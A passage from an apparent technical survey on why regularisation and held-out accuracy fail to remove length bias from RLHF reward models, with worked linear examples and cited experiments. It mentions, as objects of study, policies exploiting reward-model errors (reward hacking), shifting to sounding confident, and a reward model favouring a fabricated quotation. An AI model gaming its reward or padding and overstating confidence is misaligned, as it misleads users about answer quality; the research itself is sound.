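| 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |

The scores resemble an ordinary tuning curve. The model underfits with too little training, scores best with an intermediate amount, and gets worse with too much. Malik and colleagues did not measure reliance on length across these runs, so the table can't show whether the best-scoring model relies on length more or less than the others.

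Selecting by benchmark score also differs from the tuning described in the theory. The benchmark's prompts differ from those in the training data, and its labels mostly depend on whether an answer is correct or follows the instructions. In the part that tests precise instructions, a single language model wrote all four answers to each prompt, so differences in the writer's skill can't create a link between length and correctness. Selecting on this benchmark is a partial step towards tuning on interventional data, which would favour a stronger penalty if confounding strength is positive. The step is partial because the lengths weren't assigned at random.

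Malik and colleagues found that a reward model's benchmark score was much more strongly related to its performance in best-of-N sampling than in reinforcement learning. They tested 113 reward models on best-of-N sampling, where the reward model picks the best of N answers (here 16), and the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers. In reinforcement learning, one reward model, trained for three epochs at the highest learning rate, scored only 49.8 on the benchmark, yet the language model trained with it averaged 60.2 on nine tasks. The language model trained with a reward model that scored 68.7 averaged 59.8.

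Liu and colleagues also used benchmarks to choose data, comparing versions of their dataset by average score. They advise others to stop paying for more labels once the gains become small. Adding curated comparisons improved the score, but adding 12 million uncurated ones hardly did.

Premise 3 is true in a broad sense, since developers usually judge training choices by how well the reward model predicts preferences or correct answers. But nothing in these reports indicates that anyone tuned a ridge-like penalty for accuracy. Liu and colleagues took their learning rate and batch size from earlier work, and weight decay was too weak to matter in the two recipes that specify it. The theory's advice to raise λ above the value that predicts best assumes a tuning process that these developers didn't use.

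### Shrinking towards a pretrained model

In the linear theory, the penalty pulls the weights towards zero, where no feature affects the reward. Weight decay does the same, but in a language model it also acts on the pretrained weights. Very strong weight decay would therefore erase what the model learned from text, not just its preference for length.

Early stopping leaves the weights near their starting values. Low-rank updates have a similar effect. A developer keeps each pretrained weight matrix W₀ fixed and learns a correction AB, where A and B are much smaller matrices. Weight decay on A and B shrinks this correction, which pulls the model towards its pretrained weights. The final layer, which produces the score, is an exception because developers usually add it with random weights.

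We can extend the linear calculation to a penalty with a different target. Suppose the features are uncorrelated, all have variance 1, and the penalty is λ‖b − w₀‖², where w₀ is the starting weight vector. With unlimited data, the result is

b = (β̃ + λw₀) / (1 + λ)

where β̃ = β + Γ is the fitted vector, made up of a causal part and a confounding part. A small penalty lowers the causal error if

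Γ·(β̃ − w₀) > 0

When w₀ is zero, this is the earlier condition that confounding strength is positive. If the starting weights equal the confounding part (w₀ = Γ), the expression becomes Γ·β, which is about zero when the causal and confounding weights are orthogonal, so a small penalty no longer helps. If the starting weights contain twice the confounding part, a small penalty does harm.

In the invented reward model from earlier, a correct answer is worth 0.8 points and a hundred words are worth 0.3, so the ratio of the length weight to the correctness weight is 0.375. Suppose the two features are uncorrelated with variance 1, and the starting weights are 0.2 for correctness and 0.3 for length. A penalty of λ = 1 then gives weights of 0.5 and 0.3, which raises the ratio to 0.6. Starting weights of 0.4 and 0 would instead lower the ratio to 0.25.

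The theory of Vankadara and colleagues has no counterpart to w₀. Their assumption of unrelated directions covers the causal and confounding weights, but not what a language model learned in pretraining. Length, detail and quality often go together in pretraining text, so there is little reason to expect the model's features to be unrelated to the confounding. A pretrained model also has internal features from which training can build a reward, but no reward weights to return to, so the extended formula is only an analogy.

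### Reliance on length during training

Wang and colleagues measured both accuracy and reliance on length during WorldPM's training, and found that the model relied more on length early in training than later. This is relevant to regularisation because a shorter run may act like a stronger penalty.

Very early in training, the reward model was right in 82% of the held-out comparisons where people had preferred the longer response, but in only 57% of those where they had preferred the shorter one. With more training, the first figure stayed about the same and the second rose, so overall accuracy improved while the correlation between the model's choices and response length tended to fall. That correlation was still higher than the correlation between people's choices and length.

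Stopping WorldPM's training earlier to regularise more strongly would have produced a less accurate reward model that relied more on length. This counts against the idea that more of the same regularisation removes length from the reward. However, it doesn't isolate the effect of penalty strength, because WorldPM used each comparison only once, so later versions were trained on more data as well as for more steps.

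The linear model can produce the same pattern if length varies more than quality. For squared error and uncorrelated features, gradient descent from zero brings a weight to a fraction 1 − e^(−st) of its final value, where s is the feature's variance and t is the learning rate times the number of steps. Suppose the final weights are 1 for quality and 0.5 for length, with variances of 1 and 4. At t = 0.5, the weights are 0.39 and 0.43, so length has the larger weight. At t = 2, they are 0.86 and 0.50. The ratio of length's weight to quality's falls throughout training towards its final value of 0.5. If length varied less than quality, this ratio would be lowest at the start and rise during training.

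### Text-generation losses

Researchers have also designed regularisers specifically for reward models. GRM (Yang et al., 2024) keeps the language model's layer for predicting the next word and adds a scoring layer that uses the same hidden states. Training minimises a weighted sum of the preference loss and a text-generation loss, so the hidden states have to remain useful for writing text while the model learns to score it.

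This pulls the model towards features that predict text and helps preserve what it learned in pretraining. It does not determine how the scoring layer weights those features, so if the hidden states represent both correctness and length, the scoring layer can still use length to predict choices.

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, report results for a released GRM model with 2 billion parameters on the original RewardBench. The model was right in 89.9% of pairs where the preferred response was longer and 89.3% of pairs where the preferred response was shorter. FsfairX, a larger reward model without GRM's regulariser, scored 95.1% and 77.9%.

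The comparison seems to favour GRM, but the two reward models have different base models and sizes, so the regulariser may not be the reason. On RM-Bench, which varies the style of right and wrong answers, neither model did better than guessing when the wrong answer had the more elaborate style. GRM was right 45.7% of the time in those cases, and FsfairX 49.8%.

Liu and colleagues tested two GRM models that, like FsfairX, use Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The GRM models scored 70.3 and 69.9 overall on RM-Bench, and FsfairX scored 70.5. Other differences in training could hide a benefit, but these scores are not evidence that GRM's text-generation loss makes a reward model less sensitive to style.

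Shinoda and colleagues also used the 2-billion-parameter GRM model and FsfairX to label new comparisons, and trained language models on the labels. Answers from Llama 3 became 11% longer with GRM's labels and 20% longer with FsfairX's. For Gemma 2, the increases were 18% and 28%. Training on GRM's labels therefore lengthened answers despite its nearly equal accuracies on RewardBench, although some of the added text may have been useful.

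### Information bottlenecks

InfoRM (Miao et al., 2024) limits how much information about a response reaches the scoring layer. The network turns its hidden states into a short random code and calculates the score from that code alone. A penalty in the loss increases as the code's distribution moves away from a fixed distribution shared by all responses. If the penalty were very strong, the code would contain no information about the response, and all responses would have the same expected score.

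At moderate strength, the bottleneck favours information that predicts the raters' choices well for the capacity it uses. This can remove features that have little to do with the choices. But length uses little capacity and often helps predict the choices, as it did in the datasets that Singhal and colleagues studied, so a bottleneck may keep length and discard subtler evidence of correctness. Training would favour dropping length only if the rest of the code already predicted the same choices.

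### Penalties on the size of the reward

Developers can also penalise large differences in score directly, by adding μ times the average of (w·d)² to the loss. This looks similar to ridge but has a different effect on the weights. For squared error and unlimited data, the result is

w = β̃ / (1 + μ)

whatever the variances and correlations of the features. The penalty divides all weights by the same number, so every ranking stays the same.

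In the earlier example where length has variance 4, ridge with λ = 1 reduced the weights on quality and length from 1 and 0.5 to 0.5 and 0.4. A penalty on score differences with μ = 1 halves both weights, to 0.5 and 0.25. It also causes no leakage, so if the true weights are 1 and 0, length keeps a weight of exactly zero even when it is correlated with quality.

The same is true of a logistic loss if the features are normally distributed. Both the loss and this penalty depend only on the scores, so we can transform the features to be uncorrelated with equal variance, and the earlier symmetry argument then applies. In the linear case, the penalty has the same effect as increasing κ, which sets how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from its starting point. In a neural network, the penalty may also change the learned features.

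### Ensembles

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models. If the models are linear and share features, averaging their scores is the same as averaging their weights. Averaging partly cancels errors from random differences in training, but it does not cancel confounding if all the models learned from the same comparisons, because every fitted weight vector contains the same Γ.

More conservative ensembles use the lowest score or subtract a penalty when the scores differ. Suppose five reward models add between 0.28 and 0.32 points per hundred words. They would then add between 0.56 and 0.64 points for 200 words of padding. Using the lowest score instead of the average of about 0.60 removes only 0.04 points, because all five models reward padding at similar rates.

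Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023 that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking", meaning that language models still learned to exploit errors in the reward. Fein and colleagues similarly note that ensembles regularise the reward as a whole and cannot remove a particular feature.

An ensemble would have a better chance against confounding if its members learned from sources with different hidden causes. A model fitted to votes on a question site and one fitted to paid raters' choices might score length differently, and a conservative ensemble would then reward length less. The preference for length would remain if voters and paid raters both favour long answers, because both models would learn it.

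## What held-out preference accuracy can show about confounded features

Held-out accuracy can expose a feature that predicted the training choices only by chance, because the feature won't keep predicting choices in new comparisons. Length usually helps predict the new choices too, so held-out accuracy usually doesn't expose it.

### Why accuracy favours any feature that predicts the rater

When a reward model can't distinguish between the comparisons in a group, its accuracy on them is highest if it predicts the choice made by the majority of raters. This holds whether that choice results from rater bias, a hidden common cause or informative length.

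Suppose each of 100 held-out comparisons pairs a correct answer with a wrong one, and one of the two is longer. These invented counts show the raters' choices:

| | Comparisons | Rater picks correct answer | Rater picks wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer is longer | 60 | 54 | 6 |
| Wrong answer is longer | 40 | 16 | 24 |

With plenty of such data, a Bradley–Terry fit gives a weight of 0.9 to being correct and 1.3 to being longer. Because length has the larger weight, this reward model always scores the longer answer higher. It matches the rater's choice in 54 + 24 = 78 comparisons but picks the correct answer in only 60. A reward model that ignores length picks the correct answer in all 100 comparisons but matches the rater's choice in only 54 + 16 = 70, so its held-out accuracy is eight points lower.

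Reducing the length weight changes nothing until the weight falls below 0.9. The reward model then gives the higher score to the correct answer in the second row, but its accuracy drops to 70%, so a developer selecting by accuracy would reject any correction strong enough to help.

If held-out accuracy stays the same when a developer removes length, the other features predict the raters' choices equally well without it. If accuracy falls, the developer learns only that length helped predict those choices. Janzing objects to cross-validation because held-out data contain the same confounding as the training data. That objection applies here without any assumption about linear models or penalties.

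### Measuring reliance on a feature

Lamparth and colleagues ask what evidence would show that a developer has successfully removed such a feature. They begin with a list of measurable features, such as length, expressed confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The linear reliance of a reward model on these features is the list of coefficients from regressing its scores on them:

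g = (E[ΦΦᵀ])⁻¹ E[Φr]

Here Φ is the list of features and r is the reward model's score. The averages are over the audit distribution, which is the fixed set of prompts and responses used for evaluation. A correction for length subtracts length times its coefficient from every score. On the audit distribution, this makes the reliance on length exactly zero and leaves the other coefficients unchanged.

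The audit's result may not hold for responses unlike the ones it tested. Suppose a reward rises by 0.3 points per hundred words up to 400 words, then falls by 0.1 points per hundred. If all audit responses are shorter than 400 words, the audit measures a reliance of 0.3 points per hundred words, and the correction subtracts that amount. But if the policy writes longer responses, the corrected reward falls by 0.4 points for every hundred words past 400. The correction has then created a strong bias against length, which the audit cannot detect because it included no responses that long.

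### Outcomes of a correction

Lamparth and colleagues therefore judge a correction by the policies it produces. They compare the optimal policies for the original and corrected rewards, with the same penalty for moving away from the starting policy. They measure the change in average true reward and in every other spurious feature. A feature is spurious if, on the audit distribution, it provides no information about the true reward beyond what the prompt and the other listed features provide.

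| Average true reward | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | success | contaminated success |
| Stays the same | no effect | neutral substitution |
| Falls | over-correction | harmful substitution |

The main concern is that one bias may replace another. If a reward model favours both length and confidence, a policy that can no longer gain from length may gain from sounding certain instead. Contaminated success, in which the policy improves overall but another bias also changes, is easy to mistake for success.

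The classification depends on the list of features, and length isn't purely spurious if it carries information about quality. The outcome can also depend on the audit distribution used to estimate the correction. In a simulation with a nonlinear reward, changing only the average value of the length-like feature in the audit responses switched the outcome from contaminated success to harmful substitution.

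### Why scores on fixed responses are not enough

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated on the audit distribution can always distinguish between success, contaminated success, substitution and over-correction. The result covers accuracy, win rate, correlation with the true reward and any combination of them, and it holds even if the evaluator knows the true reward of every audit response.

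The proof uses three features, called length, confidence and quality. The true reward is quality alone, and the reward model adds up all three. On the audit distribution, the features are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. The correction removes length, leaving confidence plus quality.

The starting policy's responses also have normally distributed features with variance 1, but length may correlate with the other two. Optimising a linear reward moves each feature's average by its covariance with the reward, divided by κ, the price of moving away from the starting policy. Removing length from the reward therefore changes average confidence by −(correlation of length with confidence)/κ and average quality by −(correlation of length with quality)/κ. With κ = 1, four starting policies give four outcomes:

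| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | over-correction |

In the last row, the policy's longer responses tend to be better, so rewarding length had also raised quality. In the first row, they tend to be worse, so removing length from the reward helps. All four rows use the same audit responses, two reward models and true reward, so each audit score is the same in every row.

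The third row is an odd example of substitution because confidence falls, but the definition counts any change in another spurious feature, whether or not the policy exploits it more. If the correlation with confidence were −0.5, confidence would rise by 0.5 and the conclusion would be the same.

The theorem shows that audit scores can fail, but not how often. It also relies on audit responses that differ from what the starting policy writes. If the audit responses come from that policy and κ is known, an evaluator can weight each response by exp(reward/κ) to estimate what the optimised policy would do. The estimate becomes unreliable when optimisation favours responses that the starting policy rarely writes, because a few samples then dominate it.

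The same reasoning applies to penalty strength. Raising λ also changes the reward, and a fixed set of comparisons doesn't show how length and quality will vary together in the responses of the policy a developer will train.

### Evaluating the policy's own responses

A second theorem shows that the responses of both optimised policies, those responses' true rewards and the list of spurious features are enough to identify the outcome. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since an evaluator can use these data to calculate the averages that define each outcome. In practice, the main difficulty is obtaining the true rewards, which is feasible for mathematics or factual questions but much harder for advice.

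Lamparth and colleagues recommend a short reinforcement-learning run or best-of-N sampling with at least two starting policies from different model families. Developers should report changes in length, confidence and sycophancy. They should also report the spread of the reward scores, because rescaling a reward changes the trained policy without changing how responses are ranked. A good result rules out substitution only among the features measured.

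A survey of 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning found that none reported enough to establish success in this sense. Five showed the true reward falling in at least one setting, though the evidence for two of these came from the survey's own retests. Another twelve reported better policies but did not adequately track other spurious features. The remaining thirteen did not measure or isolate the correction's effect on true reward. Most of these methods may still work, since the missing measurements do not show that they failed.

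An audit of length bias can mislead if it pools responses to different prompts. In one retest, researchers applied post-hoc reward calibration, which estimates how the average score varies with length and subtracts the trend. They tested it on five reward models, each of which chose the best of 64 responses from a small Llama model. On AlpacaEval, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037 when they pooled responses to all prompts. Among responses to the same prompt, it rose from 0.103 to 0.116, often with the opposite sign.

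Only the second correlation affects which response wins, because selection never compares answers to different prompts. Length-controlled win rates fell for two reward models and rose for two others, each by less than two percentage points. On school mathematics problems, the share of one reward model's chosen answers that were correct fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. Preference accuracy avoids the pooling error because both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, but it still uses fixed responses.

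### A length penalty that lowered factual accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues also tested a correction during reinforcement learning. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts with scores from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from each score per hundred tokens. The training algorithm, GRPO, generated four responses to each prompt and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. They ran each penalty with four random seeds, for 600 steps per run.

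The researchers measured length on 50 held-out prompts, and accuracy on 1,000 open-ended trivia questions from TriviaQA and 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The model also generated an estimate of how likely each trivia answer was to be correct. The discrimination score in the table is the chance that a correct answer had a higher estimate than a wrong one.

| | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
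|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Mean stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Discrimination score | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |

The larger penalty made answers shorter, less accurate and more confident. With this penalty, the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy was wide, from 29% to 52%, but lay below the interval of 53% to 58% without a penalty. Reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain the damage, because training without a penalty didn't cause it. Multiple-choice accuracy held steady, so a developer who checked only MMLU would have missed the problem. The penalties had no clear effect on how often the model changed its answer when a user objected.

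Lamparth and colleagues classify this as harmful substitution. They argue that reward models score confident statements higher and that a length penalty discourages hedging. But they did not test whether the policy was responding to a reward for confidence, and confidence rose by only four points while accuracy fell by fifteen.

Some of the damage may be over-correction, because the larger penalty left answers 22 tokens shorter than before training, whereas unpenalised training had lengthened them by only 12. The smaller penalty brought length close to its starting value, but four runs were too few to establish its effect on accuracy or confidence. The experiment used one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts, so it shows that a length penalty can do this kind of harm but not how often it does.

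### How well accuracy predicts the trained policy

Accuracy could still be a useful guide if more accurate reward models usually produced better policies. *It Takes Two* (2024) comes closest to testing this for ordinary held-out accuracy. It trained ten reward models on different amounts of StackExchange data and measured their accuracy on a test set from the same source. The reward models and policies were all Llama 2 models with seven billion parameters. More accurate reward models generally led to better policies, but beyond a certain level, further gains in accuracy didn't improve the policies.

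Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on labels with different amounts of added noise. They optimised a policy against each model and judged it by treating each of the other models in turn as the true reward. According to Lamparth and colleagues' summary, the rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and policy quality was 0.75 for best-of-N sampling and 0.61 for proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Testing accuracy on more responses per prompt raised the correlation by only about 0.05.

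Those correlations may overstate how well accuracy tracks quality when features are confounded. Random label noise lowers both a reward model's quality and its accuracy, but a confounded feature such as length can raise accuracy while lowering quality, as in the invented counts above.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) compares several measures by how well they predict people's preferences for the language models trained afterwards, and accuracy on human comparisons predicts them best. A reward model's worst results across categories may predict more than its average, because a policy can exploit a weakness in any one category. Malik and colleagues found that their benchmark scores closely tracked best-of-N results, but that reinforcement learning could go badly wrong when the reward model and the policy came from different model families. The highest-scoring reward model is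 therefore not always the best choice for a given policy.

Accuracy is less useful for separating reward models that are already similar. *R-Align* (2026) examines generative reward models, which write out their reasons before giving a verdict. Their accuracy on HelpSteer3 ranged only from 73% to 76% and had a correlation of 0.366 with the performance of the trained policies. A score that included a check of the written reasons had a correlation of 0.947. The narrow range of accuracies may partly explain the difference. Lamparth and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which extra training changed a reward model's accuracy by at most one point, yet human raters found the resulting policy more useful (57.8% versus 50.9%).

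Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, explain why equally accurate reward models can have different effects. In their simplest model, training raises a response's score inside the policy at a rate equal to

probability of the response × (its reward − the average reward)

Suppose a mediocre response has a probability of 0.5 and a reward 0.1 above average, while an excellent one has a probability of 0.01 and a reward 0.8 above average. Multiplying each probability by the reward above average gives rates of 0.05 and 0.008, so the mediocre response gains about six times as fast. This can stall training for a long time. A reward model that mistakenly gives the mediocre response a low reward could therefore speed up progress. Mistakes about responses that the policy almost never writes have little effect.

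Accuracy counts all these mistakes equally. Shang and colleagues developed versions that count mistakes according to their likely harm. Across Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, these usually predicted the trained policy better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak. The harm from a given weight on length therefore depends on how often the policy writes long responses to begin with, which comparisons between other models' responses cannot show.

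### Length-balanced comparisons

Developers could improve the test set by discarding comparisons until longer and shorter responses win equally often, as Singhal and colleagues did with training data. Always choosing the longer response would then be no more accurate than guessing.

In the invented counts above, the longer answer won 78 comparisons and the shorter one won 22. A balanced test set would contain those 22 and another 22 chosen at random from the 78. On this set, the reward model that always prefers the longer answer would score 50% and the one that ignores length would score about 71%, so the better reward model would now rank first.

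Balancing works here because nearly all of length's advantage came from the weight given to length itself. It can mislead if longer answers win because they tend to be better. Suppose the longer answer is correct in 80 of 100 comparisons, and raters pick the correct answer 80% of the time regardless of length. The longer answer wins 68 comparisons, 64 where it is correct and 4 where it is not, and the shorter answer wins 32. After balancing, raters appear to pick the correct answer 65% of the time when it is longer and 89% of the time when it is shorter.

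A Bradley–Terry fit to the balanced data gives correctness a weight of 1.39 and being longer a weight of −0.75, although these raters ignored length. If such a test set also included pairs of equally good answers, a reward model that prefers the shorter one would score higher on it. Balancing removes the whole association between length and choices, including the part that exists because longer answers tend to be better. Developers would need to know how large that part is to avoid replacing one length bias with another.

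### Edited pairs

Editing a response shows how one change affects a reward model's score. *DynaCF* (2026) describes a test that rewrites the preferred response to neutralise verbosity, formatting or tone while keeping its meaning. The test measures how much the score gap between the preferred and rejected responses changes, and whether their order flips.

The invented reward model from earlier gives 0.8 points for a correct answer and 0.3 per hundred words. It scores a correct 300-word answer 0.5 points above a wrong 400-word answer. If the correct answer is cut to 100 words without losing content, it scores 0.1 points below the wrong one. Ordinary accuracy would count the original pair as a success and would not detect this reversal.

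Researchers can also test suspected biases one at a time by editing responses. *RewardExplainer* (2026) uses a language model to add a property to a response or remove it, then checks whether the reward moves in the predicted direction. Lamparth and colleagues cite an audit of the Skywork reward model used in their length-penalty experiment. The auditors tested 17 properties by rewriting responses without changing their length. The reward model favoured 10 that a language-model judge disliked, including a fabricated quotation from a named official.

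Such tests identify a property's effect on the reward, but whether that effect is a mistake depends on what else the edit changed. For edits that change quality, *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) explicitly assumes that the features relevant to quality do not cause the spurious ones. Length often violates this assumption. Editing an answer about descaling a kettle to include the amount of vinegar makes the answer better but also longer, so the change in reward combines the effects of quality and length.

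Padding avoids this problem, but a reward model's reaction to it doesn't reveal why raters made their original choices.

### Labels for correctness

RewardBench 2, a benchmark by Malik and colleagues, has 1,865 prompts in six areas. About 70% of the prompts come from people's real conversations with language models and had not appeared in earlier tests. In most areas, programs, language models or people check the answers, so the labels don't depend on raters' preferences. If the checks are sound, a reward model that favours long answers won't score higher just because raters prefer them, but it can if correct answers tend to be longer.

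Another part of the benchmark uses questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The score depends partly on whether the reward gap between correct and incorrect answers exceeds the gap among the correct ones. Because it reflects the size of rewards as well as their order, it could expose a reward model that gives large bonuses for irrelevant differences. But answers such as "red" and "green" are similar in length, so comparing them reveals little about whether the model rewards length.

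Scores on *RM-Bench* (2024), the style benchmark mentioned earlier, correlated with how well reward models chose among a language model's answers to programming and mathematics problems. Lamparth and colleagues point out that the top-ranked model's 70.1% average in the original results hides a large difference. The model was right 89.0% of the time when the correct answer had the more favourable style, 74.7% when the styles matched, and 46.6% when the wrong answer had the more favourable style. Reporting these figures separately reveals the model's reliance on style. But the benchmark's responses are fixed, so the results don't show what a policy will do after training.

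### Comparisons from other raters

If a reward model relies on a link between users' aims and length in a product log, it should lose accuracy on comparisons by paid raters who receive prompts at random.

Accuracy can also fall because the new raters want different things. Lamparth and colleagues cite three psychiatrists who scored identical responses using the same written criteria and agreed poorly, partly because they followed incompatible clinical approaches. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) accounts for such differences by testing whether reward models fit individual users. Its scores correlate better with the quality of policies adapted to those users than other benchmarks' scores do. The benchmark is useful to a developer who wants to serve each user's preferences, but it would treat a user's fondness for padding as a preference to satisfy.

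Testing on choices from different raters also cannot reveal a bias that both groups share. Lamparth and colleagues report how well simple rules reproduce people's choices in two datasets, PRISM and Chatbot Arena. Choosing neutrality over information matched 58.0% of the relevant choices in PRISM and 40.8% in Chatbot Arena, so testing on Chatbot Arena could expose a reward model that had learned this rule from PRISM. Choosing the longer response matched 57.7% and 57.1%, so a reward model that learned to favour length from one dataset would lose almost no accuracy when tested on the other.

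## Where learned reward models depart from the linear model

The fourth premise of the argument is that reward models resemble the linear model of Vankadara and colleagues. A reward model built on a language model can break four of that model's assumptions:

| Assumption | What a reward model does instead | Effect of a stronger penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Features are fixed | Training changes them | Depends on how the network combines features |
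| Many small confounders act in random directions | Much of the confounding may fall on length | Shrinks quality along with length |
| Effects add up | The value of length depends on the prompt and the user | Can leave a similar length bonus for every prompt |
| Causal and confounding weights are unrelated | Raters reward length and quality together | Shrinks the whole reward without improving its rankings |

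Length still helps predict held-out choices despite these departures, so tuning for accuracy can leave it in the reward. The departures matter more for the claim that a stronger penalty would remove length.

### Features that change during training

In the linear model, training only sets a weight for each feature. Fine-tuning a language model also changes how strongly each feature affects the hidden states, and this changes what a ridge penalty does. Two small networks illustrate this. Both are trained with squared-error loss on unlimited data, with uncorrelated features of variance 1.

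Suppose each feature has its own path through the network, with a weight w = a·b that is the product of two trained numbers. Ridge penalises a² + b². For a given w, this sum is smallest when a and b are equal in size, and it then equals 2|w|. The network therefore minimises

(w − w̃)² + 2λ|w|

for each feature, where w̃ is the unpenalised weight. This is a lasso penalty, which subtracts λ from every positive weight until the weight reaches zero. If the unpenalised weights are 0.8 for correctness and 0.3 for length, λ = 0.1 gives 0.7 and 0.2, and λ = 0.3 removes length completely.

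Now suppose all features pass through a shared hidden layer instead. The same reasoning gives a penalty of 2λ‖w‖ on the whole weight vector, which shrinks every weight in the same proportion and leaves rankings unchanged. Learned features can therefore make a penalty more effective against length, but this depends on the network's architecture and on length starting with the smaller weight. If length has the larger weight, the penalty in the network with separate paths removes the weight on correctness first.

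Fine-tuning can also make a reward model rely on a surface feature that it previously almost ignored. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes a reward model fine-tuned on pairs in which the preferred responses were more polite but also contained 37% more hedging words. The rank correlation between the model's score gaps and the difference in hedging rose from 0.07 to 0.26. The correlation for length was already 0.34 before this training. These figures don't show whether the hidden states changed or only the weights on them.

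### One easily learned feature

Length can strongly affect a reward model even if it only weakly predicts people's choices. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found only a modest link between length and preference, too weak to separate chosen from rejected responses.

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a nine-billion-parameter reward model on Skywork comparisons and tested it on RM-Bench. The model was right 87.6% of the time when the correct answer was longer or more heavily formatted than the wrong one, 70.6% when the styles matched, and 42.4% when the wrong answer was longer or more heavily formatted. They attribute this partly to the data, in which style predicts the choice, and partly to training, which may exaggerate the pattern.

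The theorem's formula still applies if all the confounding falls on length, but the resulting penalty does little to correct it. For example, if the fitted weights are 0.8 for correctness and 0.3 for length, and the whole length weight comes from confounding, then confounding strength is 0.3²/(0.8² + 0.3²) = 0.12 and the best causal penalty is 0.14. This penalty reduces the length weight to 0.26 and the correctness weight to 0.70. The correct length weight is zero, but ridge can't bring it near zero without removing most of the correctness weight.

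### Penalties and shortcuts in neural networks

In research on image and text classifiers, a shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere. Experiments mostly show that a stronger general penalty does not remove shortcuts.

In an early example, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples with 300 inputs (*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*). One input always determined the label. Another agreed with the label 90% of the time but was ten times as large. The classifier scored below 40% on test data in which the large input agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

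A model can rely on a large input with only a small weight, which keeps the sum of squared weights low. Gradient descent on a logistic loss favours solutions with a low sum of squared weights even without a penalty, and adding a ridge penalty didn't prevent the problem.

Held-out accuracy would have helped here. The classifier was right about 90% of the time where the shortcut agreed with the label and 30% elsewhere, so it would score about 84% on new data from the training source. A classifier using only the reliable input would score 100%. Held-out accuracy helps less with preference data, which usually have no feature that predicts the label perfectly.

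Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, studied models given some features known to be causal and an unlabelled mixture of causal features and shortcuts. They penalised only the mixture. In linear models, ridge and lasso worked when the shortcut was correlated only with the known causal features, but both increased reliance on the shortcut when it was correlated with causal features in the mixture. In a neural network, the penalties failed even when the shortcut was correlated only with the known causal features.

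According to Proposition 1 in the same paper, ridge never increases the weight on a shortcut. The proof shows that ridge shrinks the weight vector along principal directions, which doesn't imply that it shrinks the weight on each feature. The earlier leakage example is a counterexample, since ridge raised the weight on length from zero to 0.133.

Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, argue, by contrast, that weight decay gradually moves networks from shortcuts to real features because shortcuts need larger weights, the reverse of the situation Puli and colleagues studied. Their experiment gives this claim little support. They trained a small image classifier on pictures with coloured borders that matched the class 95% of the time, then tested it on pictures without borders. Accuracy fell from 58–69% with weak weight decay to 55–58% with intermediate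 values and 26–44% with strong weight decay.

Weight decay can help when the training method also has information about which features are spurious. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) tested methods that use masks marking the irrelevant parts of images. On one dataset, weight decay was among the most important settings for resisting spurious features. But one of the methods failed without any masks, and changing the weight decay made no difference.

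*Spreading a Shortcut Can Reverse AdamW's Advantage over L2* (Ortega, 2026) shows that the type of penalty matters too. Ortega trained small networks to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and twos. Extra inputs carried a shortcut that agreed with the label 95% of the time and had the same total strength whether it occupied 4 inputs or 196. The table compares the networks' accuracy at the same training loss when the shortcut pointed to the wrong label.

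| Training method | Shortcut on 4 inputs | Shortcut on 196 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic gradient descent with ridge | 46.9% | 46.9% |
| Adam with ridge | 46.4% | 50.6% |
| AdamW with weight decay | 76.8% | 24.0% |

With stochastic gradient descent, a stronger ridge penalty made the network rely more on the shortcut. AdamW's weight decay acts roughly like a cap on each weight. If the cap is B, the combined weight on a shortcut spread over k inputs can reach B√k, which is 2B for 4 inputs and 14B for 196. The cap therefore hardly restricts a shortcut spread over many inputs, though it does restrict a concentrated one. In a reward model, the cap's effect on a length shortcut would depend on how each layer's parameters represent length.

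These figures are hard to apply to reward models for two reasons. First, Ortega's weakest non-zero weight decay for AdamW would by itself shrink weights by 78% over the run, compared with about 0.05% for WorldPM. Second, the effect was much smaller when the shortcut agreed with the label 80–90% of the time. Length agreed with the label even less often in the datasets Singhal and colleagues studied, where the longer response won only 56–63% of comparisons.

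### Stronger and weaker spurious correlations

In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) varied the frequency of spurious patterns in the training data, rather than the penalty. They planted patterns in 10% or 90% of the examples in nine datasets and trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, producing 162 models.

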